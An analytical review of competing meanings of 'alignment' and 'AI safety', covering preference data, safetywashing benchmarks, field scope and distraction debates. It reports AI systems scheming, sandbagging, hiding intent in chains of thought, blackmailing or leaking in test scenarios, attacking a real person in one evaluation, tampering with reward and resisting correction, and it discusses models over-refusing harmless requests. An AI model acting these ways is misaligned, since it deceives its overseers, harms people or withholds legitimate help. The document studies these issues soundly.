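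The institute had evidence for its diagnosis. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked as often as before. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation. Takeover avoidance is the closest of the three readings, since a capable system did damage outside the test in pursuit of a goal. But the testers had set that goal, as with the forged approval. Two organisations independently called this kind of case an alignment problem, but it is hard to place in the scheme.

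The European Union's AI Act contains the phrase "alignment with human intent", which seems to refer to preventing loss of control. The phrase is in one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law and impose no duties. It appears in a list of risks from general-purpose AI models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the words just before it concern "unintended issues of control". Models that copy themselves are a separate item on the list, and so is harmful bias, which suggests that the lawmakers, like Anthropic, kept social harm apart from alignment. Without this context, the phrase could be read as task reliability, which would include an AI that competently helps a fraudster. The lawmakers didn't specify which humans' intent counts.

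Jha and colleagues have a more practical complaint, that the Act's provisions on evaluating models call for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without distinguishing between the meanings of "alignment". An auditor checking a model's alignment could test for demographic bias or for the ability to replicate itself, and the methods for one are of little use for the other.

### Who pays, and for what

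What a funder means by "alignment" determines who gets money, though that meaning may appear in the eligibility criteria rather than the definition, as in Christiano's call for proposals. The UK AI Security Institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, so its use of the word matters to people who never see its tests.

In *Autocompleting inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2025) observes that the main funders of commercial AI research want a return on their investment, and argues that developers in practice align their models with "whatever is conducive to commercialization". This is a claim about what AI is in fact aligned to, whereas the three readings are about what it ought to be aligned to.

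Zajko studied documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published between 2022 and 2024, including their instructions to the workers who rate a model's answers. The companies had worked hard to stop racist and sexist output, which Zajko explains by saying that such output is bad for business. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users taught it to produce slurs, and a scandal of that size could have ended ChatGPT too. The companies also had a limited idea of equality. They wanted models to treat people neutrally, especially by race and gender, but did not address deeper inequalities.

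This is plausible, but the documents can't show that profit was the decisive motive, because a company could have made the same choice out of decency. Cases where the two motives favor different choices would be better evidence. For example, Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests, which must annoy paying customers. Yet Zajko could reply that the company is protecting its reputation. The argument would then be hard to test, because it would explain both choices that please customers and choices that annoy them.

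Critics with other worries have reached similar conclusions. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, which is concerned with long-term harms, complains that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". In terms of the three readings, its complaint is that task reliability gets the funding and the name "alignment" at the expense of takeover avoidance. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, a commentary on political power, describes alignment as the way a company controls what its model can and cannot output.

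### Thick alignment

Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, wants to keep the word "alignment" and broaden its meaning. The podcast conversation *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026) discusses her distinction between thin and thick alignment. Thin alignment is the technical work of getting reliable outputs from a range of inputs, which Nelson calls the "bare minimum". "Thick" comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick description" meant recording the relationships and interactions in a place before trying to explain them.

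Nelson's main example is young people who became attached to chatbots and, in some cases, harmed or killed themselves. Those chatbots had probably passed some safety testing and were "to some degree, aligned". But people were using them for therapy and companionship, which Nelson thinks developers could have anticipated and discussed before release. This kind of case is close to the centre of what Nelson means by alignment, whereas Anthropic's system card places its tests for suicide and self-harm outside the alignment chapter.

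Jha and colleagues classify thick alignment under social judiciousness, which suits the example but misses part of the idea. Nelson is describing a way of making decisions, one that involves more kinds of people and starts earlier, as much as a property of a finished system. It is modeled on the research on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. That research didn't prevent a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but Nelson credits it with how quickly the international community agreed that this was wrong. Nelson's team at the White House had tried something similar for the *Blueprint*, setting aside two hours every Tuesday to talk with anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. Asking what is aligned and to what leaves out who gets to answer, and Nelson sees that as much of the problem.

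*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* is about damage to public institutions, but it uses "alignment" narrowly, for faults that developers can fix in a model. In this usage, a single toxic output is an alignment problem, while a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions that swamp a government agency are a "sociopolitical risk". Those submissions could arrive even if every model involved had good values and did what its user intended. Nelson would presumably still call this a failure of alignment.

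## Do the different meanings of "alignment" conflict in practice?

A company can promise aligned AI in a mission statement without saying what "aligned" means, but it has to be more specific when it trains a model. The training data is often a record of which answers people preferred, and somebody has to write the question that those people answer. Kirk and colleagues write that an abstract idea of alignment must at that point be "calcified" into particular behaviours and ways of measuring them. If the meanings of "alignment" conflict, the conflict should show up at this stage.

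### Four ways to make the word precise

Kirk and colleagues describe two choices that a team makes when it collects such data. The first is what the raters will judge, which can be broad, such as which answer is "better", or specific, such as which answer is more honest. The second is who decides what "better" or "honest" means. The team can fix a single meaning in prescriptive guidelines, or take a descriptive approach and leave the meaning to the raters. Kirk and colleagues took this distinction from research on hate speech. A platform enforcing its rules needs all its moderators to apply the same definition, while a researcher studying how people perceive hate speech wants to know where they differ.

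They sorted existing datasets and guidelines into the four resulting cells. One example of each is:

| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Ratings of summaries: raters pick the best summary, following a detailed account of what a good one is like | Chatbot Arena: internet users pick the better of two models' answers, and nobody tells them what "better" means |
| **Specific** | OpenAI's guidelines on political bias in ChatGPT: reviewers follow precise rules with worked examples | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: workers interpret both words "as they see fit" |

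Whether a dataset is prescriptive or descriptive determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. If two raters disagree in a prescriptive dataset, one of them has probably misread the guidelines, and the team can average out the error. In a descriptive dataset, the disagreement may be what the team wanted to learn about. Kirk and colleagues found both positions on the same page of one paper, which called the evaluation of a summary subjective and then treated differences of opinion as noise.

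When a team leaves the definition open, its dataset depends on who does the rating, so it isn't neutral. The raters have often been a small group of crowdworkers in the United States, or whichever internet users were interested. Kirk and colleagues expect this to matter little in extreme cases, since most raters will assume without instructions that a model shouldn't help anyone to kill. They expect more disagreement over borderline cases.

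### The same two answers under different instructions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. Answer A says yes and gives reasons. Answer B sets out the main arguments on each side without choosing between them. One company tells its raters to prefer the answer that responds most directly to the question, while another tells its raters to prefer the answer that doesn't take sides on a controversial subject. A rater who follows the instructions would choose A for the first company and B for the second, and both companies would call the result alignment data.

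A reward model trained on such data gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual method, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

σ(*r*A − *r*B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If A and B start with equal scores, the first company's label widens the gap in A's favour by exactly as much as the second company's label widens it in B's favour.

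If somebody pools the two datasets, the result depends on their relative sizes. When a share *p* of the labels favours A, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With equal shares the gap is zero, and the reward model learns nothing from this comparison about whether to take sides. If three quarters of the labels come from the first company, the gap is about 1.1 in favour of the direct answer. The resulting policy depends on how many labels each company bought, and neither company chose it.

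Preference datasets do conflict in practice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven of them, identifying features that differ between paired answers and estimating how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning the rater's preference, with length held constant. In Anthropic's data, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 percentage points less likely to win. In data from Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 points less likely to win. Both datasets are in the descriptive column of the table, so neither set of raters had a definition to follow. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contentious subjects, answers that gave definitive opinions were 8 points less likely to win, while in the Reddit data definitive answers were 8 points more likely to win.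 *Feedback Forensics* (2025), another comparison of preference datasets, likewise found little or no preference for less harmful answers in arena data.

These differences can't be attributed to the instructions alone, because the raters, questions and candidate answers also differed, but they do matter for training. When Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena data, it picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 comparisons in which people had voted against a refusal, the score rose to 46.2% with no loss on the test's other subjects. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mix may contain contradictory signals.

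Even a single project can train a model to one standard and evaluate it by another. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The difficulty was practical, since a model that learns to refuse some requests may start refusing innocent ones, and the right level of caution depends on the application. They disclosed the change in priorities, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values, found no mention of how OpenAI ranked its objectives for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

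### Two arguments that the aims compete

Jha and colleagues argue that a realistic technical step can advance one of the three readings of alignment (task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance) and set back another. This is a stronger claim than saying that companies disagree over policy. Two companies with different rules about controversial questions could each train their own model.

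Their first argument distinguishes harm caused by incompetence, as when a predictive policing system learns crude or biased associations from its data, from harm caused by competence that serves the wrong end. A takeover is the extreme case of the second kind, since only a very capable system could manage one. If researchers find a way to make a language model state fewer falsehoods, someone worried about misinformation will welcome it, but someone worried about takeover may object because the model has become more competent. A model that understands its own situation better could also scheme more effectively against its overseers or sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test.

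The strength of this argument depends on how the researchers reduce the falsehoods. It applies if they give the model more knowledge. But a model taught to say "I don't know" when it is unsure may gain little that would help it seize power, and its overseers get more accurate reports. The argument also applies to almost any improvement in a model's abilities, so it is more relevant to the old dispute over whether to build more capable AI than to hallucination in particular.

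The other argument distinguishes positive alignment, which means giving a system properties people want, from negative alignment, which means keeping out properties they don't want. The two can be logically equivalent, since a system that does only what its developers want does nothing they don't want. In practice, they require different checks. A developer can test whether a model solves a fixed set of mathematics problems, but can't list every way it might go wrong. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more often than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of questions about people. Jha and colleagues use them to illustrate how a model can improve at mathematics while getting worse in an unintended way.

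That example is weaker than it looks because hallucinations also harm users who want correct answers, so it shows a trade-off between two kinds of reliability. Training on a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, is a better example because it can help with one aim and damage another. A developer may train the model to keep offensive or alarming content out of this text, which improves the product and, by the standard of task reliability, its alignment. But Jha and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues suggesting that such training can leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. That would make a scheming model harder to catch by reading its working.

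### The case that most work serves everyone

Jha and colleagues take seriously the objection that such cases are rare and that the aims mostly support each other. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data may reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover, with little loss of the abilities that customers pay for. Testing by outside organisations can uncover a hidden backdoor, an unreliable product or a system that works against its users. Anthropic's experiments with its constitution served two of the readings at once, which also suggests that the aims can support each other.

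They reply that even outside testing can go wrong, because an official who doesn't separate the meanings of "alignment" may order the wrong audit. They add that anyone who believes in broad complementarity must give a positive argument for it, and say they haven't found one in the published literature.

The point about audits shows that a vague word can waste money, but it doesn't show that the aims conflict. An official who knew the difference between them could order an audit for each. As for the burden of proof, a few plausible conflicts are enough to refute the claim that all alignment work serves every aim, but they can't show how common conflict is.

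The conflict between the three readings has so far been argued but not yet measured, as Jha and colleagues say themselves. They suggest experiments to find out how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming, and whether a model that understands its situation better is also better at sandbagging.

### Safety scores that follow ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks actually measure general ability. They compared finished models instead of testing interventions. If the benchmarks do measure general ability, a company can train a larger model, report a better safety score and describe ordinary progress as safety research, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

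They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They turned every benchmark round where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

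A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
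| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation could depend on the metric used, as it did for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues recommended that developers report the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, and claim a safety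 gain only if safety had improved more than general progress would explain.

Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory was a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning, which is more than their figures can support. Their alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure whether an answer pleases people. The result weakens the case for treating user preference as evidence of safety in general, but it is little evidence of whether a model would try to take control, which neither benchmark was built to detect. A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still matter. The correlation may mean that the problem shrinks as models improve, in which case, as Ren and colleagues point out, safety researchers can work on something else.

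The figures also bear on whether the meanings of alignment conflict. If the same models took both tests, the correlations for MT-Bench and WMDP biosecurity can both be true only if those two benchmarks correlate at −39% or lower. In that case, the models that gave better answers in conversation also tended to know more that could help someone make a biological weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, yet one could judge it less safe because it can produce dangerous material that GPT-2 could not. But a pattern across models doesn't show what effect a particular method has, and a developer may be able to remove hazardous knowledge and keep the rest.

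### What later tests found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and most of its benchmarks tested what a model wrote rather than what it did. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and some of the tests had the model act as an agent and use tools. They measured capability with two knowledge tests and reported correlations on a scale from −1 to +1. More capable models tended to do better at customer-service tasks (+0.60) but behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail somebody or leak information (−0.44). Capability had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards (+0.08).

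When Wang and colleagues widened the group to about 40 models, the figure for the fictional scenarios moved to −0.16 and the figure for jailbreaks to +0.34. Chance could explain both changes. A model's capability is therefore a poor guide to how safely it behaves. The developer seems to matter more, since models from different companies differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar.

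Wang and colleagues found that testing only a few models can give misleading results about the conflicts that Jha and colleagues describe. With seven models, they found what looked like a clear trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

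The benchmarks themselves also had faults. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm, which tests models on harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. A model can therefore look safer because it is incompetent, and making it more reliable would lower its safety score. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the group, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18, but on R-Judge it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as safe.

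### Aligned parts and the whole

All of these tests examine one model at a time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that fully aligning every model would not be enough to make a society safe, because alignment "does not compose". Aligned systems may behave badly as a group, and a well-behaved group may still do damage when it operates under institutions and incentives that its developers didn't plan for.

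Predictive policing shows how this argument differs from the one about incompetence. Jha and colleagues used it as an example of a system that learns badly from biased data. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues in which the system can go wrong even when the data are accurate wherever police are present. If the system sends more officers to a district, they observe more crime there, and the system then sends still more officers. A better model of the recorded crimes wouldn't break this loop.

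Großmann's argument about groups of AI agents relies on several recent experiments. In one, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models that had learned to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, agents conformed to one another until the whole population held the opposite of the opinion each agent held by default. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They are evidence that safety training doesn't automatically carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than saying that aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

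Someone worried about takeover could answer that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophe, and that runaway policing and unethical business plans are problems for others to solve. Großmann replies that this assumes we can predict which problems will become catastrophes, when in a complex society a small change can have very large effects. The reply is fair, but the same objection would apply to any safety measure with a limited purpose. Großmann accepts that technical alignment is still useful for controlling risk, and objects mainly to the idea that AI development could safely resume once someone solves it.

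## Should "AI safety" cover present-day harms as well as catastrophic risk?

If alignment alone can't make a society safe, as Großmann argues, people need a broader term for the rest of the work, and "AI safety" is the obvious candidate. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, found that by early 2024 people were already using it for human extinction, biased algorithms and a lack of diversity in AI-generated images. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Some researchers want the term to be that broad, while others want to reserve it for catastrophes.

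### Any work that reduces harm

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broad use. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as AI-assisted terrorism and autonomous AI that turns against people. It doesn't cover every moral question about AI. For example, whether a company has the right to make certain decisions about people is a question of legitimacy, and using AI to improve political representation is a way of doing good rather than preventing harm.

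Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most people in the field would accept this definition if asked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early agenda from 2016, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" and set no minimum size for the harm. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field's operative concept of AI safety, which determines what people actually apply the term to, is narrower than its manifest concept, the one they think they are using.

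Their evidence comes mostly from the field's descriptions of itself:

- Wikipedia's article starts with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.
- A 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues defines machine-learning safety "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".
- An introduction to the subject by Richard Ngo, which the Alignment Forum recommends to newcomers, explains the need for "AGI safety" by the prospect that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.
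- A 2022 guide by Samuel Bowman uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, while granting that "AI safety" is vague enough to mean other things.

This evidence is uneven. People can emphasise one risk without excluding the others, and Ngo may have been naming only one part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject that reading but give little argument against it. Evidence of how conferences, funders and companies treat borderline work would be stronger.

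They also object to narrowing AI safety to a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in a system, estimating their likelihood and reducing them. That would exclude some of the work most concerned with catastrophe, such as philosophical research on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a definition to explain what unifies the field's central research and to help reduce harm. On the first point, they note that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods don't depend on the size of the harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems, so researchers who study misinformation, for example, already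 know something about how AI could permanently undermine democracy.

On the second, they compare imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are expected to prevent. Another does the same but counts only catastrophic harms from future systems, so it automatically marks down some useful projects and leaves experts on present harms out of policy discussions. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the team that claimed a lesson for future systems would count as doing "safety". A company could also talk about safety while resisting rules on what its products do now.

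One objection to the broad definition is that it would take priority away from preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents the most harm, it will still come first, though they suspect it won't.

The reply holds for a community that ranks everything on its merits, which is how they have described theirs. Real funders and agencies can't compare every project with every other. With a broad remit, they might spread their money evenly or fund whatever is in the news. A definition of the field doesn't tell them how to rank projects, and someone who prefers the narrow meaning may only be claiming that these institutions do worse with a broad one.

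### What the published research is about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to find out what AI safety researchers had been working on. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with designing, training, running or removing a system. The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and tracing links from 11 influential works added 117. They kept 383 after removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

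They sorted the papers by the risk addressed:

| Risk, most studied first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a system reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | The designers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals don't match people's preferences |
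| Unsafe exploration | An agent does damage while it learns by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody alters the inputs or training data to make a system fail |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include the InstructGPT paper among their examples of work on control enforcement. The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in their last and smallest group. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They think defining it by existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety by another route, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt that AI poses such a risk resist safety measures in general.

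The review shows that there is a large technical literature on ordinary failures. It is weaker evidence of what "AI safety" means, because a search for "robust" was bound to find papers on noisy data. It also left out most preprints and all the online forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge are central to some of the communities involved. And they didn't search for "fair" or "bias", so their results support including unreliable classifiers in AI safety more than including discrimination.

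Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used the opposite definition, counting a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put the robustness of ordinary models in a separate class. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, and in 2025 it overtook ethics, which had 6.0%.

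Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, and none named Black communities. Among the ethics papers, 78% mentioned such harm. Part of this difference arose because the classification rules classed most work on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro admit this, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, however they were classified, and found that only three described the racial harm in the language of safety.

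Some of the other papers found that safety measures had caused harm. Filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, disadvantaged racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this work as ethics. They illustrate the drawback of defining "AI safety" narrowly better than anything in the field's self-descriptions, because a researcher who builds such a filter needs to know about the fault.

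### Reasons to keep it narrow

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "broadening definitions is usually foolish" and that separate problems generally call for separate thinking. He thought that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use AI fairly when they give loans should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on existential risk, wanted people to name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes.

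Present-day harms and catastrophic risk seem to call for different methods. An auditor can compare a bank's decisions for different groups of applicants, have the model corrected and check again a year later. Researchers have no past human extinctions to study to learn how to prevent one. In Silva and Oduro's count, 38% of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers, while 10% of ethics papers studied people, compared with 1% of safety papers. Silva and Oduro regard this as a failing of safety research, but a defender of the narrow meaning could call it a sensible division of labour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about hate speech and bombs doesn't fully answer that defence, because two harms can have the same cause, and perhaps the same remedy, and still need different tests of whether the remedy worked.

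The most familiar reason for a narrow definition is scale. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who believed that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". If Tegmark and Hinton are right about the danger, preventing it deserves a great deal of money, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini could give that work high priority without changing their definition. Scale is a reason to narrow the name only if a broad name would make that priority harder to maintain.

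Defenders of the narrow meaning can also argue that catastrophic risk is neglected. Even under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This count probably understates the effort, because it excluded preprints and company reports, and because much of the interpretability work, which made up another 35%, may serve the same purpose. Still, a funder who wanted more work on scheming could reasonably fear that a wider category would make the shortage harder to see.

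Albergotti argued for focus. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti wrote that the people who guard against bioweapons probably shouldn't also make sure that AI-generated pictures reflect ethnic diversity. A broad definition also carried a political risk. Someone who attended a meeting of the committee that advised the White House on AI feared that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". The British and American governments have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

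However, the comparison with workplace safety supports a different boundary from the one Yudkowsky wants. Safety inspectors care about a single worker's broken arm as well as explosions, but they leave out other *kinds* of harm, however large. Similarly, a car crash that injures one person is a safety matter, but *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety in AI, notes that people question whether air pollution is a matter of car safety.

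Drawing the line by the size of the harm can also mean recognising hazards too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One definition in that field counts only harms on the scale of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether giving an AI slightly the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions. An engineer would want to record the mistake much sooner.

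People who work on present harms also define "AI safety" narrowly. *Astra* (2026), an Indian classification of AI safety risks in public digital services such as education and lending, lists 37 kinds of risk but excludes existential and catastrophic ones as too speculative for the systems India now uses.

### On whose terms?

Yudkowsky suspected that researchers on AI bias were broadening the word "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". But Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had tried to narrow it when it announced its institute in 2023. Albergotti, whose view was closer to Yudkowsky's, recalled that for most of the previous decade a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term "AI safety", while people who studied bias and surveillance thought of themselves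 as working in separate fields. That may be right, but past usage doesn't determine who should decide the term's meaning now that governments use it.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and his co-author Nelson observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called the dominant technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. This goes further than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to admit more topics, because on this view even someone who cares only about future systems needs the social sciences.

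In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) study the people who gave "AI safety" its narrow meaning. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and the study of existential risk. They examine how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models while reading about safety in the evenings, and then realises that the same community is shaping what politicians think about AI.

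Money helped, including grants that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave to many such projects before FTX went bankrupt in 2022. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to take a term off teaching, without looking into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said that non-profits from the same movement were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much attention that was taking up.

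This helps explain how one meaning of "AI safety" could become standard among people who had never had to defend it to outsiders. It doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI, since a close-knit and well-funded group can be right.

Some critics are wary of the broad meaning as well. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Many people who worked on present harms welcomed the speech. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was less enthusiastic because it still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

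### Do distant risks distract from present ones?

The most common objection to the narrow meaning is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is more moderate in its *Position Paper*, taking long-term risks seriously but objecting when AGI is the only focus.

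The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on a chain of causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes some possible chains and questions each one. In one, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which increases hype and investment, which crowds out concern for present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. In another, talk of extinction makes technology executives prominent, and they use their position to resist regulation. Executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they might be just as prominent if nobody had mentioned extinction.

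Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from present harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

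Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the group that had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

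*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this to show that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because Hoes and Gilardi measured how a few headlines affected survey answers, while Metcalf's complaint is about whom Congress listens to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

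Silva and Oduro's counts give a little evidence that safety has not pulled researchers out of ethics on a large scale. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 while safety papers multiplied, and they stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. A large shift of researchers should have lowered that share. However, the share did fall to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language conferences, and nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown if safety research had not expanded.

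People who campaign against catastrophic AI risk may have their own reason to talk about present-day harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, but that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

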